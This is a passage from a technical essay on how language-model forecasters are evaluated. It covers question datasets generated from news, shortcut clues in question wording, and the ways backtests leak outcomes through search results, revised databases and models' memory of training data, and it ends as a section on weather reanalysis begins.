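A language model can write a forecasting question from a news article that reports the outcome. In July 2025 the Guardian reported that Ukraine's parliament had confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister, and Chandak and colleagues' pipeline turned this into a question about who would hold the post by 17 July. The model that wrote the question also supplied a line of background about the coming vote, a deadline, the official source for resolving the question and the answer format. It copied the answer from the article. A forecaster with no information from after June can then attempt the question as if the vote were still ahead.

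People might well have asked some of the generated questions beforehand, but many would occur only to someone who had read the article. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Daniel Paleka and his co-authors give examples from a dataset that Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren generated from daily news. One question asks whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Another asks whether a recall of apple juice will grow to 133,500 cases. Both resolved "yes". Paleka and his co-authors judge that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are of this kind, though they call this judgment subjective.

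News-generated questions also lean towards events that happened, since newspapers rarely report when nothing changes, such as when schools stay open. Other outcomes are missing for less obvious reasons. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company shut down in early 2025, the answer would be zero, but newspapers would have little reason to mention it by then, so a question writer working from news would probably never ask. One partial fix is to alter each question slightly so that the new version resolves the other way. This balances "yes" and "no" answers better but leaves the questions as oddly specific as before.

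Forecasters can't simply favour "yes" on questions that begin with "who" or "where", but these questions still presuppose that something happened. In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, the forecaster has to name who will give Harvard one week to produce records for a review of its exchange visitor programme. The forecaster therefore learns from the question that somebody will set this deadline, which would have been hard to predict.

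### A classifier with no news to read

Paleka and colleagues measured how accurately a model could answer forecasting questions using only clues in their wording. They used DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, and gave it no articles, so it had almost no information to forecast with. They fine-tuned it to pick the right answer on earlier questions, then tested it on later ones. For yes/no questions, they balanced the data so that always giving the same answer would score 50%.

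| Questions | Guessing | Classifier's accuracy | Share of the gap between guessing and a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' news questions, four choices | 25% | up to 80% | up to 73% |
| The same method, rebuilt with a newer model and better prompts | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Metaculus, yes/no | 50% | 55% | 10% |
| Manifold, yes/no | 50% | 59% | 18% |

A high score on the original news questions is no evidence of forecasting skill, because a model whose only news since 2021 came from the training questions got up to four in five right. Splitting the questions by date did not prevent this, because the later questions came from the same pipeline. Better question writing removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing, but the model still scored well above chance.

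The classifier did much worse on questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which are written by people. Part of that difference may come from the format, because a four-choice question includes three wrong answers invented by a language model, which may be easy to recognise, and a yes/no question has none. The paper is inconsistent about which format produced the higher result. Its main text reports over 80% on yes/no questions, while the appendix describing the experiment reports up to 80% on four-choice ones. If the main text is right, the questions being compared were all yes/no, so the format would not explain the difference.

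The test also does not show how the classifier found the answers. Paleka and colleagues believe it picked up only easy shortcuts. But the training questions came from recent news, so it could also have learned legitimate forecasting knowledge from them, such as who holds an office or which team keeps winning. Testing the classifier on the four options without the question would help distinguish shortcuts from knowledge, because anything it still got right would mostly reflect how the options were written.

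The result also does not show that any published forecaster relied on such clues. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the flaws they found would lower anyone's reported performance. For the port insurer, the result makes it more realistic to assume that a forecaster that relies on a shortcut could easily pass a holdout from a carelessly built pipeline.

### OpenForesight and the questions its filters removed

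Two of the researchers behind the classifier test, Shashwat Goel and Jonas Geiping, later worked with Chandak on a more careful pipeline. It produced OpenForesight, a set of 52,183 training questions. The team used reinforcement learning on these questions to turn Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's open model, into OpenForecaster 8B. The model made eight attempts at each question, each with an answer and a probability, and the training made the better-scoring attempts more likely. It could read up to five passages from news articles published at least a month before the question's recorded resolution date.

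Of the 744,963 candidate questions, 295,274 passed the first filter. Keeping only the best question from each article left 157,260, and removing those that still gave away the answer left 150,500. The team then dropped questions with numeric answers, which left 62,279, and finally questions that resolved before 2024. About 45% of the answers in the finished set are names of people and another 20% are locations. More than three quarters of the source articles came from two outlets, Forbes and the Hindustan Times.

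Chandak and colleagues also tested how training on questions with giveaways, which appeared in over 40% of the selected questions, affects a forecaster. They trained Qwen3-8B three times with identical settings: on 30,000 unfiltered questions, on 30,000 questions from which they had removed the giveaways, and on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter. They tested each model on 207 clean questions generated from Guardian articles with the same recipe. Training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse. Training on the questions with the giveaways removed improved it, and training on the fully filtered set gave the best results with a third as much data. However, all 10,000 fully filtered questions came from Forbes, so the choice of outlet may have contributed to the last improvement along with the filters.

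The team suggest that the unfiltered questions taught the model to look for the answer in the question, a habit that would fail once the answer was no longer there. They could see the damage because they had removed such giveaways from the Guardian questions. If they had tested the model on held-back questions that still contained giveaways, the same habit would probably have raised its score.

The filters missed a hint in the Harvard question, whose background mentioned that the US Secretary of State periodically issues directives to universities. Before training, the model named Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, because the retrieved articles described her dispute with Harvard. Late in training, it correctly named Marco Rubio, who was Secretary of State, and cited the background in its written reasoning. This is only one example, and a human forecaster would use the hint too.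 But the model improved by reading the question more closely, and someone asking about a real future deadline would not know which official to mention.

Late reporting is another problem, because an article may describe something that happened months earlier, and the question then gets a resolution date long after the outcome became public. When the team looked up the true dates for their test candidates, about 30% of the generated dates were off by more than a month. In such cases, the rule that articles must be at least a month old cannot keep out the answer. The team corrected the dates in the test set but not in the training set, where doing so would have been too expensive. They argue that late reporting should not affect comparisons between models. That holds only if all the models benefit equally, and Paleka and colleagues warn that systems can differ in how much they exploit a benchmark's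 flaws.

### OpenForecaster on questions from other sources

The 302 questions in the main test come from different outlets and months than the training questions, and they were also produced differently. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, wrote 1,000 candidates. The team kept the 85% that another model could usually answer using a search engine and, of those, the 64% whose corrected dates fell in the test period. They then reviewed the rest by hand and removed questions that were too local, already settled or open to more than one answer. These steps make the test set cleaner than the training data, but still only partly independent of it.

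OpenForecaster answered 33% of these questions correctly, give or take about five percentage points. Its probabilities scored better than those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 15 times its size. The models' scores fell gradually from May to August. Clues in the wording should help as much in August as in May, so the decline suggests that the models were also using knowledge of the world, which goes out of date. Only 47 of the questions resolved in August, so this is weak evidence.

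OpenForecaster had by far the highest accuracy of the models tested on FutureX, whose questions another group selected, and came close to the best Brier score. These results are better evidence of forecasting skill than those on the 302 questions, because neither the question writer nor the answers came from the training pipeline. But the team could use only 86 FutureX questions, so each model's accuracy is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way.

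A third comparison used 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus that resolved between May and November 2025. OpenForecaster did better than several larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but much worse than GPT-OSS-120B, which it had outperformed on questions made with the team's own recipe. OpenForecaster's training included 2,000 Metaculus questions from 2024, so this test is closer to a temporal holdout for yes/no questions than to external validation.

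The team had added those 2,000 questions because of an earlier experiment, in which they trained Qwen3-8B separately on three sets of 20,000 questions: free-form news questions, yes/no questions from Manifold, and an equal mixture. Their score for free-form answers runs from −1 to 1, where higher is better, and a model that always states zero confidence gets 0. On the Guardian questions, free-form training raised this score from −0.009 to 0.086 and accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4%. It did not improve results on yes/no questions from Metaculus. Manifold training did, but it barely helped on the Guardian questions, where the score reached only 0.004. Training on the mixture improved results on both the Guardian and Metaculus questions.

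So a gain on questions produced by the training recipe disappeared on questions from elsewhere. The model may have learned the question writer's habits, or it may have learned a skill that the Metaculus questions don't require. To answer a free-form question, a forecaster has to think of candidate answers, pick one and estimate how likely it is to be right. A yes/no question supplies the candidate, so the forecaster only has to estimate a probability. The Manifold result fits the second explanation, since training on one platform's yes/no questions helped with another's. But Manifold and Metaculus questions resemble each other in other ways, because people write both for forecasters to bet or vote on.

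Two further tests would help separate these explanations. If free-form training on news also improved answers to free-form questions that people had written without reference to an article, the model would have learned more than the question writer's habits. If the training failed to improve answers to yes/no questions generated from the same news, format would be the more likely obstacle. The FutureX results cannot separate them, because the questions were yes/no or multiple choice and the version of OpenForecaster that did well on them had already trained on the 2,000 Metaculus questions.

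Chandak and colleagues also checked whether the model's forecasts were consistent with one another, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. They applied ten such checks to questions about events up to 2028. The checks don't require outcomes, so they avoid label error. The main text reports improvements of 44% on a measure based on the sure profit a bettor could make from the inconsistencies, and 19% on a statistical measure. But the aggregate figures in the appendix are 15% and 4%, and on the check that compares an event with its opposite, the model became 46% and 37% worse. Even a clear improvement would be weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the opposite-event check perfectly.

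### The recipe in later work

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two versions of one model on larger sets of outside questions. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search a news archive and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket, and called the result AlphaBet. As a baseline, they trained another copy with the OpenForecaster recipe on 52,183 newly generated free-form news questions. Both versions then forecast later Polymarket events and 343 FutureX questions from spring 2026. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2.

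| Forecaster | Polymarket accuracy | Polymarket Brier score | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before forecasting training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained on news-generated questions | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| Trained on Polymarket questions (AlphaBet) | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |

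AlphaBet's evaluation uses a temporal holdout of Polymarket events and another source, FutureX. AlphaBet's Brier score improved by about 14% on both, so almost all of the gain measured on the training pipeline carried over to FutureX.

Both tests of the model trained on news questions, FutureX and Polymarket, use questions from other sources. After training, the model's accuracy rose slightly on both, but its Brier score improved on FutureX and worsened on Polymarket, where it ended up close to the score from assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes. Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty, as the 95% intervals before and after training overlap on both tests.

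The answer format may explain much of the Polymarket result. The news-trained model gave a single answer with a confidence, as it had learned to do, and Ye and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other options. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event's eight possible outcomes have chances of 50% for the first, 40% for the second and 10% for the other six together. If it reports all of these probabilities, its expected Brier score is 0.59. If it can report only "the first, 50%", the equal division worsens the expected score to 0.71. The Polymarket test events had about eight outcomes on average, so the conversion could easily account for more than the 0.034 that the news-trained model lost. On FutureX, where the model's score improved, the team used the benchmark's own answer format.

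Ye and colleagues offer another explanation. The news-trained model had learned from fixed passages instead of doing its own research, and at test time it searched and read less, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 before training. They used 1,000 news-generated questions to choose the best version of this model but don't report its score on such questions. Readers therefore can't tell how much of its improvement on questions from the same recipe carried over to Polymarket and FutureX.

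The company Eternis also trained a forecaster on OpenForesight. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, audited the dataset before they studied the model. They found 429 cases in which two parts of the dataset shared a question number, but the questions and answers differed in every case, and no test question shared a number with a training question. This rules out one simple error, copying numbered training questions into the test data. The audit looked only for exact matches, so it would not detect questions based on two outlets' versions of the same event.

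In the same study, the forecasts depended heavily on the supplied articles. The Eternis model was right 86% to 94% of the time, depending on the test set, when the articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. The audit does not separate mentions that are legitimate evidence from those that leak the result. Mentions are often legitimate, since an article from the month before a vote will name the leading candidate, but they can be leaks if the newspaper behind the question reported the event late.

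Sarfati and colleagues have no score for the Eternis model on forecasting questions from outside OpenForesight, but they tested it on two parts of that dataset. On the 302-question test, the model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.758. On additional questions from Al Jazeera, the AUC was 0.587, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the first score was a poor guide to the second even within one dataset. A new outlet is unlikely to explain the drop, because Al Jazeera was also one of the five outlets behind the 302 questions. The additional questions cover later months, and some came without any retrieved articles, so the model may have had less information.

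Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, adapted the recipe to the numeric questions that OpenForesight leaves out. They generated 1,000 questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, and asked 11 models for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Ranges from the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained it 79.1% of the time, and those from the worst 61.5%. Sampling error with 1,000 questions is about two or three percentage points, too small to explain the shortfall. However, the main results include no numeric questions from another source, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the questions.

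Two of the three sample questions that Qin and Andriushchenko print mostly concern past events. One asks how many deaths officials will have confirmed by October 2025 in the crash of Air India Flight 171. The aircraft crashed in June, and the models could search news from January to August. The other asks how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035, which governments settled in November 2024. A model that finds the right article can give a narrow and correct range for either, so the ranges may be even less reliable for genuine forecasts. But the recorded answer to the climate question is 300, and the printed question does not mention billions of dollars. If a model wrote the sum out in full and the scoring did not allow for that, a correct answer would count as a miss.

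## Audits of past-event tests for leaked and remembered outcomes

In a *backtest*, a system forecasts events that have already happened, using only information supposedly available at an earlier date. Forecasting teams rely on backtests because waiting for new questions to resolve can take months. The drawback is that the outcomes are already on record when the test runs. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature leakage, which comes through the material a forecaster reads, from parametric leakage, which comes through its training data. The DeBERTa test looked for clues in the wording of questions, so detecting either kind of leakage requires different methods.

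### Leakage before language models

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers from 17 fields that had found leakage in their own field's research, with 294 affected studies in total. By May 2024 the running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. The total doesn't show how common leakage is, because some of the source papers examined a single study and others more than a hundred. The available rates vary widely, from 18 of 122 studies in one review of neuroimaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that the total is a vast underestimate, since systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies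 they sample.

Kapoor and Narayanan classify leakage into eight types. Four involve mixing training and test data: having no test set, processing both sets together, choosing features using both, and leaving duplicates across the split. A fifth is using features that stand in for the outcome, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. In the other three, the test set does not match the claim because it contains data from before the training data, includes patients who are also in the training set, or is a biased sample. This definition is broad enough that using a same-pipeline holdout to make a claim about the world outside the pipeline could count as leakage.

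They also reanalysed research on predicting civil war from indicators such as national income, poverty and type of government. Of 124 papers, 12 focused on prediction, tested on held-out data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and these were the only ones that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Filled-in values are estimated from other entries in the table, so those in the training data can contain information from the test cases. Two other papers misused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as features. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Nobody could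 have found these errors without the code and data.

### Four ways a backtest can give away the outcome

Databases often overwrite old values. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example: in 2002 Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many data services no longer carry the original figures. A backtest set in 2000 that used one of these services would give the forecaster figures that were not published until 2002. Daniel Paleka and his co-authors do not estimate how common this is.

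Selecting only questions that had resolved by a certain date can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A backtest run in 2025 can include the question only if it has already resolved, and by then it can only have resolved "no". A forecaster that knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing anything about the Queen. Similarly, if a dataset contains only questions that had resolved by January 2024, the answer to whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 must be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be inferred this way. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the date of the test.

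Search results can also reveal the outcome, even when a filter excludes later pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked for pages from before 2020, the top results were about American politics. One had the wrong date, and another explained the Electoral College, which had little to do with that search until a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The ranking of such an article reflects later events, even if its text is all old. The paper gives only examples, but others have since measured how often date filters fail.

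Finally, a model's training data may include information from after its stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not confirm that this was a leak, because newspapers had discussed a possible November visit in October and the model might have guessed the day. They also have no estimate of how often this problem occurs. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

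### What date-filtered search lets through

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested search-engine date filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 searches, and the team fetched about 100 pages from Google that were supposedly older than the question. They did the same with DuckDuckGo. GPT-OSS-120B then rated each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (directly revealed the answer).

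For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained a major leak, and for 41% and 55%, respectively, at least one page gave the answer outright. Some pages had changed since publication, such as a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 and had entries up to 2023. An article from 2016 contained no later information in its text, but its sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Later information was more common for older questions, presumably because the pages had had more time to change. It appeared in 46% of the Google pages for questions from 2021, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

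To measure how such leaks affect scores, the team had the same model forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages at all, and 0.108 with only the pages that contained major leaks. Leaks would probably improve the score less in a typical backtest. The team chose these questions because the answer was available, and gave the model about five leaked pages alone, whereas a real search would have mixed them with some 70 clean ones. Using one model as both judge and forecaster could also exaggerate the effect, since it would misread a page the same way in both roles.

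In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results at the time instead of reconstructing them later. From 14 September 2026, they collected results from four search services every two days for 150 open prediction-market questions. After the markets had settled, they ran the same searches again with date filters. The new results effectively revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. Date filters also wrongly exclude undated pages that a forecaster could have read at the time.

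The saved results contain no outcomes from after the search, so they allow a cleaner backtest, provided the model's training also ended before the questions opened. But changing the search service still moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between the models tested.

Stricter filters can remove most leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) audited a sample of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. A language model flagged 137, or 1.37%, for stating facts from after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the remaining results. Even so, about 0.3% of the unflagged results could contain leaks, so the true leak rate could be as high as 1.7%. A low rate per result can mean a high rate per forecast. If a forecaster read 50 results per forecast and leaks occurred independently at 1.37%, about half of its forecasts would draw on at least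 one leaked result. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the share smaller.

Filtering search results doesn't remove what a model remembers from training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) therefore adds a check on the individual claims in a model's reasoning, and has the model redo its forecast if a claim relies on later information. In tests on 2,769 yes-or-no forecasts, controlling the search and checking the claims worked better together than either did alone. But a check on written claims would miss remembered information that can influence a forecast without appearing in the reasoning.

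### An audit of 675 cancer trials

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, looked for both kinds of leakage in one backtest. The task was to forecast whether a Phase 3 cancer trial would finish or stop early. The data came from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that keeps every earlier version of each record, so Fezzi could check what each field contained before the outcome. The test used 675 trials that started after 2015, of which 166 stopped early. The forecasts came from four language models and a gradient-boosted tree, a standard machine-learning model trained on 1,691 earlier trials.

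Fezzi began with enrolment, the number of patients in the trial. At registration this figure is part of the trial's design, but once the trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number with the actual one. A trial that stops early has usually recruited fewer patients than planned. The median ratio of actual to planned enrolment was 1.02 for completed trials and 0.47 for stopped ones. Ranking the trials by this ratio alone gave an AUC of 0.755, while ranking them by planned enrolment, the only figure available in advance, gave 0.455, which is no better than guessing.

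The tree model's AUC was 0.716 with actual enrolment and 0.556 without it, so about three quarters of its apparent skill above guessing came from a field that partly records the outcome. Removing the field lowered the language models' AUC by only 0.024 to 0.051. The leak had therefore made the tree model look more competitive with the language models than it was.

| Forecaster | AUC on the 675 trials, full record | AUC without enrolment | Trials named by exact registry number | AUC on 136 later trials, without enrolment |
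|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.923 | 0.899 | 69% | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.874 | 0.844 | 63% | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.868 | 0.828 | 43% | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.767 | 0.716 | 46% | 0.574 |
| Gradient-boosted tree | 0.716 | 0.556 | – | 0.566 |

Fezzi next tested whether the language models remembered the trials, by removing the title, registry number and enrolment from each record and asking the models whether they recognised the trial and could give its number. The models gave the exact eight-digit number, which they could not have worked out from the design, for 43% to 69% of the trials. Asking whether they recognised a trial was useless, because every model said yes to at least 89% of them.

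Fezzi also asked the models for each trial's outcome, because recalling a trial's number does not show that a model has memorized how the trial ended. The models' definite answers were right 72% to 87% of the time, but 75% of the trials ran to completion, so a model could do nearly as well by always answering "completed". The answers also ranked the trials with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.82, which a constant answer cannot do. In another test, the models were given only the number and title and could use anything they had memorized. They came within 0.016 of the AUC they had reached with the full record minus enrolment, so the design details added nothing measurable once the models had a trial's number and title.

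### Why the date of publication does not test recall

A common test for recall is to group trials by when their results were posted and check whether scores drop in the newest group. On Fezzi's data, this test seems to show little sign of recall by the language models. Without enrolment, Claude's AUC was 0.915 for results posted by 2022, 0.887 for 2023 and 2024, and 0.886 for 2025 onwards. The tree, which cannot remember outcomes from the internet, declined much more with the full record, from 0.789 to 0.550. This contrast is not enough to conclude that the newest trials were harder and that Claude coped with them through skill.

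But results appear in the registry a median of 12 months after a trial is completed, and news of the outcome can come out sooner. Every trial in the test had finished collecting its main data before Claude's training cutoff in June 2026. Claude could name 66% of the trials in the newest group by registry number, nearly as high a share as in the whole set. If a model may have seen the outcomes in all three groups, steady scores across them are as consistent with recall as with skill.

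The tree's decline came from the enrolment leak. In the oldest group, stopped trials had enrolled a median of 63 patients and completed ones 311, so low enrolment revealed the outcome. Stopped trials in the newest group had run for longer and enrolled a median of 358, more than the completed ones. Enrolment no longer separated stopped trials from completed ones, so the tree lost most of its apparent skill. The tree was therefore a poor measure of how hard the newer trials were to predict.

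### Trials that ended after the cutoffs

To find outcomes the models were less likely to have seen, Fezzi collected 136 other trials whose status first became final on or after 1 December 2025, the cutoff for GPT-5.5. The models read the last version of each record from before that change, with enrolment left out. Their AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, compared with 0.72 to 0.90 on the 675 trials under the same conditions. Only Claude and GPT-5.5 were clearly better than guessing.

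Part of this drop may come from the models no longer being able to rely on memory, and part from the new trials being harder to predict. The tree can't be used to separate the two, since it had almost no skill on either set once enrolment was removed. The 136 trials are also not equally new to every model, because 93 of them became final between GPT-5.5's cutoff and Claude's, which is six months later.

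Fezzi used this difference to test whether Claude led because it remembered outcomes. On the 93 trials that Claude could have seen and GPT-5.5 could not, Claude's AUC was only 0.010 higher. On the 43 trials that became final in July 2026 or later, after both models' cutoffs, it was 0.237 higher. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should have been larger on the 93 trials. Claude's more recent general knowledge should also have helped it most on those trials, which makes the small lead there harder to attribute to memory. Two similar comparisons involving Gemini, whose cutoff is in March 2026, had results in the same direction, but their intervals included zero.

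The comparison is fragile, however, because only nine of the 43 latest trials stopped early. The ranking of a few trials could account for much of Claude's large lead, and the Gemini comparisons relied on the same 43. The result also covers only differences between models, so memory could still account for a good part of both Claude's and GPT-5.5's scores on the 675 trials.

Even the latest trials do not provide external validation, because they come from the same registry as the others and their labels come from the same status field. Fezzi made one change to the selection, no longer requiring trials to have posted results. But a trial that ran out of money still gets the same label as one whose drug did not work, and lack of efficacy was the stated reason for only 15.7% of the stopped trials in the original data. The registry can also be slow to update. Of the 136 trials, 27 had finished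 collecting their main data before 2024, so some outcomes may have been public long before the status changed. The latest trials are a temporal holdout with less leakage, and a drug company that wanted to predict which treatments would fail would need different labels.

### Correcting a backtest score

Fezzi's comparison of models with different cutoffs addresses a problem that *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) analyses in general terms. A model can score better before its cutoff than after it without any leakage, because it legitimately knows more about the period just before the cutoff and its knowledge then goes out of date. Auditors often treat this difference in scores as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data.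 Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier score relative to human crowd forecasts.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 Metaculus questions. The researchers told the models to use only what they would have known at an earlier date, then compared their performance on questions that resolved before each model's cutoff and questions that resolved after it. A later paper on central-bank text cites the result as a 52% gap between pretended and true ignorance. Telling a model to forget is unlikely to work, but a gap measured across the cutoff can include differences in how recent the model's knowledge was.

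Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone cannot show how much leakage has improved them. If a model's Brier score on questions from before its cutoff is 0.12, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.12 to 1. Adding more questions makes the 0.12 estimate more precise but does not narrow that range.

They also show why a faint memory can matter. Suppose leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. If the honest forecast would have had a squared error of b, leakage reduces that error by

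b × w(2 − w).

If a model without leakage would have given a probability of 0.4 to an event that happened, its squared error would have been 0.36. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 1, the forecast becomes 0.7 and the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. If the forecast without leakage was already 0.95, there was almost no error to remove. Leakage therefore improves scores most on outcomes to which the model would otherwise have given a low probability.

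To correct a backtest score for leakage, an auditor needs outside evidence, such as the scores of a second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the model under test has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.17 on later ones, while the second model scores 0.16 and 0.19 on the same sets. The second model's score worsened by 0.03 without any leakage, so the auditor attributes only the remaining 0.02 to leakage and adjusts the first model's earlier score from 0.12 to 0.14. This assumes that, without leakage, both models' scores would have changed by the same amount. A much weaker model is a poor control. In one case, replacing a well-matched control with GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the estimated leakage to 0.055, although the comparison with the matched control had found no significant leakage.

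The other option is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff. This assumes that ordinary knowledge fades gradually, while remembered outcomes stop at that date. A jump suggests leakage among questions just before the cutoff, but is not enough by itself to correct the whole backtest.

Zhang and Stadie checked their methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of an open Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that the news-style documents about forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. Each question had between 0 and 64 documents. On questions with no documents, the copies scored about the same. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063.

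The jump method found the planted leak at the right date but estimated its size as 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the leaked copy learned to favour "no". This made it worse on questions after the cutoff, which widened the jump. Adjusting a score by this method can therefore overcorrect for the leak.

Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump at the cutoffs of four leading commercial models when they used other companies' models for comparison, but the test could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11. When they instead compared one of the four, GPT-5.5, with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made in real time, they found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. Only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, and the two comparisons do not clearly agree. The method did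 work on a set of programming problems with documented contamination, where it found jumps for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their own cutoffs and at no other date.

### What models remember about economic growth

Economists use language models to read central-bank documents for clues about the economy, but a model reading a statement from 2021 may have learned in training that inflation rose in 2022. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured this memory using ChronoGPT, a family of small models each trained only on text from before a fixed date. The researchers could therefore always pick a version whose training text predated a given outcome.

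In one test, researchers gave each model the name of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first official estimate of US growth had been above or below 2%. The models had no document to read, so they could rely only on memory or on general associations with the period. Models that could not have learned most of the answers still reached AUCs of up to 0.64, apparently because they associated certain dates and eras with strong growth. An auditor who used 0.5, the AUC expected from random guessing, as the baseline would have mistaken this for recall.

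Seven modern open models had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.83. Six did significantly better than a reader assembled from ChronoGPT versions that had stopped training before each outcome, so they remembered something about which years had strong growth. It is unclear whether they remembered individual quarters, because few years contained both strong and weak ones. The modern models are also mostly larger, and their lead over a ChronoGPT version trained through 2024 was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

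Fezzi's recall test also needs a baseline. A model that was not trained on a trial's outcome might infer it from the trial's design and report it as remembered, so the AUC of 0.72 to 0.82 for remembered outcomes may overstate recall. An exact registry number is better evidence of recall because a model has almost no chance of guessing it.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested a popular shortcut, which is to infer that a document was in a model's training data if its words are unusually predictable to the model. OLMo-2 is an open model with a searchable training corpus, so they could check whether the corpus contained each of 416 documents from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. Among documents of the same type and year, predictability hardly distinguished those in the corpus from the rest (AUC 0.54). The committee's documents in the corpus also stopped in November 2022, a year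 before the model's stated cutoff. Stated cutoffs can thus be too late as well as too early, and an auditor who looks for a jump at the stated date may be checking the wrong date.

The final test measured whether remembered outcomes improved forecasts. It added each model's reading of the documents to a statistical estimate of current growth and compared the errors over 150 monthly forecasts. Relative to the ChronoGPT reader that could not have known the outcomes, the models that could have known them ranged from 0.9% more error to 3.4% less. But with so little data, the smallest reduction the test could reliably detect was about 9% to 13%, so remembered outcomes could have improved the forecasts by several percent without the test showing it.

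### What remains after a clean audit

An audit can prove that a particular leak exists and sometimes measure its effect, as Fezzi did with enrolment. A negative result is weaker evidence, because it covers only the routes the auditor checked and effects large enough for the test to detect. Recording forecasts before the outcome exists removes the need for most of these checks.

Even without leaks, the port insurer's backtest would not be external validation. Suppose the team had saved every article at the time, kept only questions that could have resolved either way by the test date, and used a model that had finished training before any of the closures. The resolver would still record the closure of one terminal as the closure of a port, and quiet weeks at small harbours would still be missing. To find such errors, the team would have to compare its forecasts with the harbour authorities'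 own logs.

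## Weather forecasts scored against reanalysis and against station readings

Weather forecasters already have readings from thousands of weather stations, which are equivalent to the harbour logs. They also have *reanalysis*, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis called ERA5, and their developers usually test them on later years of it. Researchers can score the same forecasts against both records to see how much the score depends on the choice of record.

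### How ERA5 combines observations with a model

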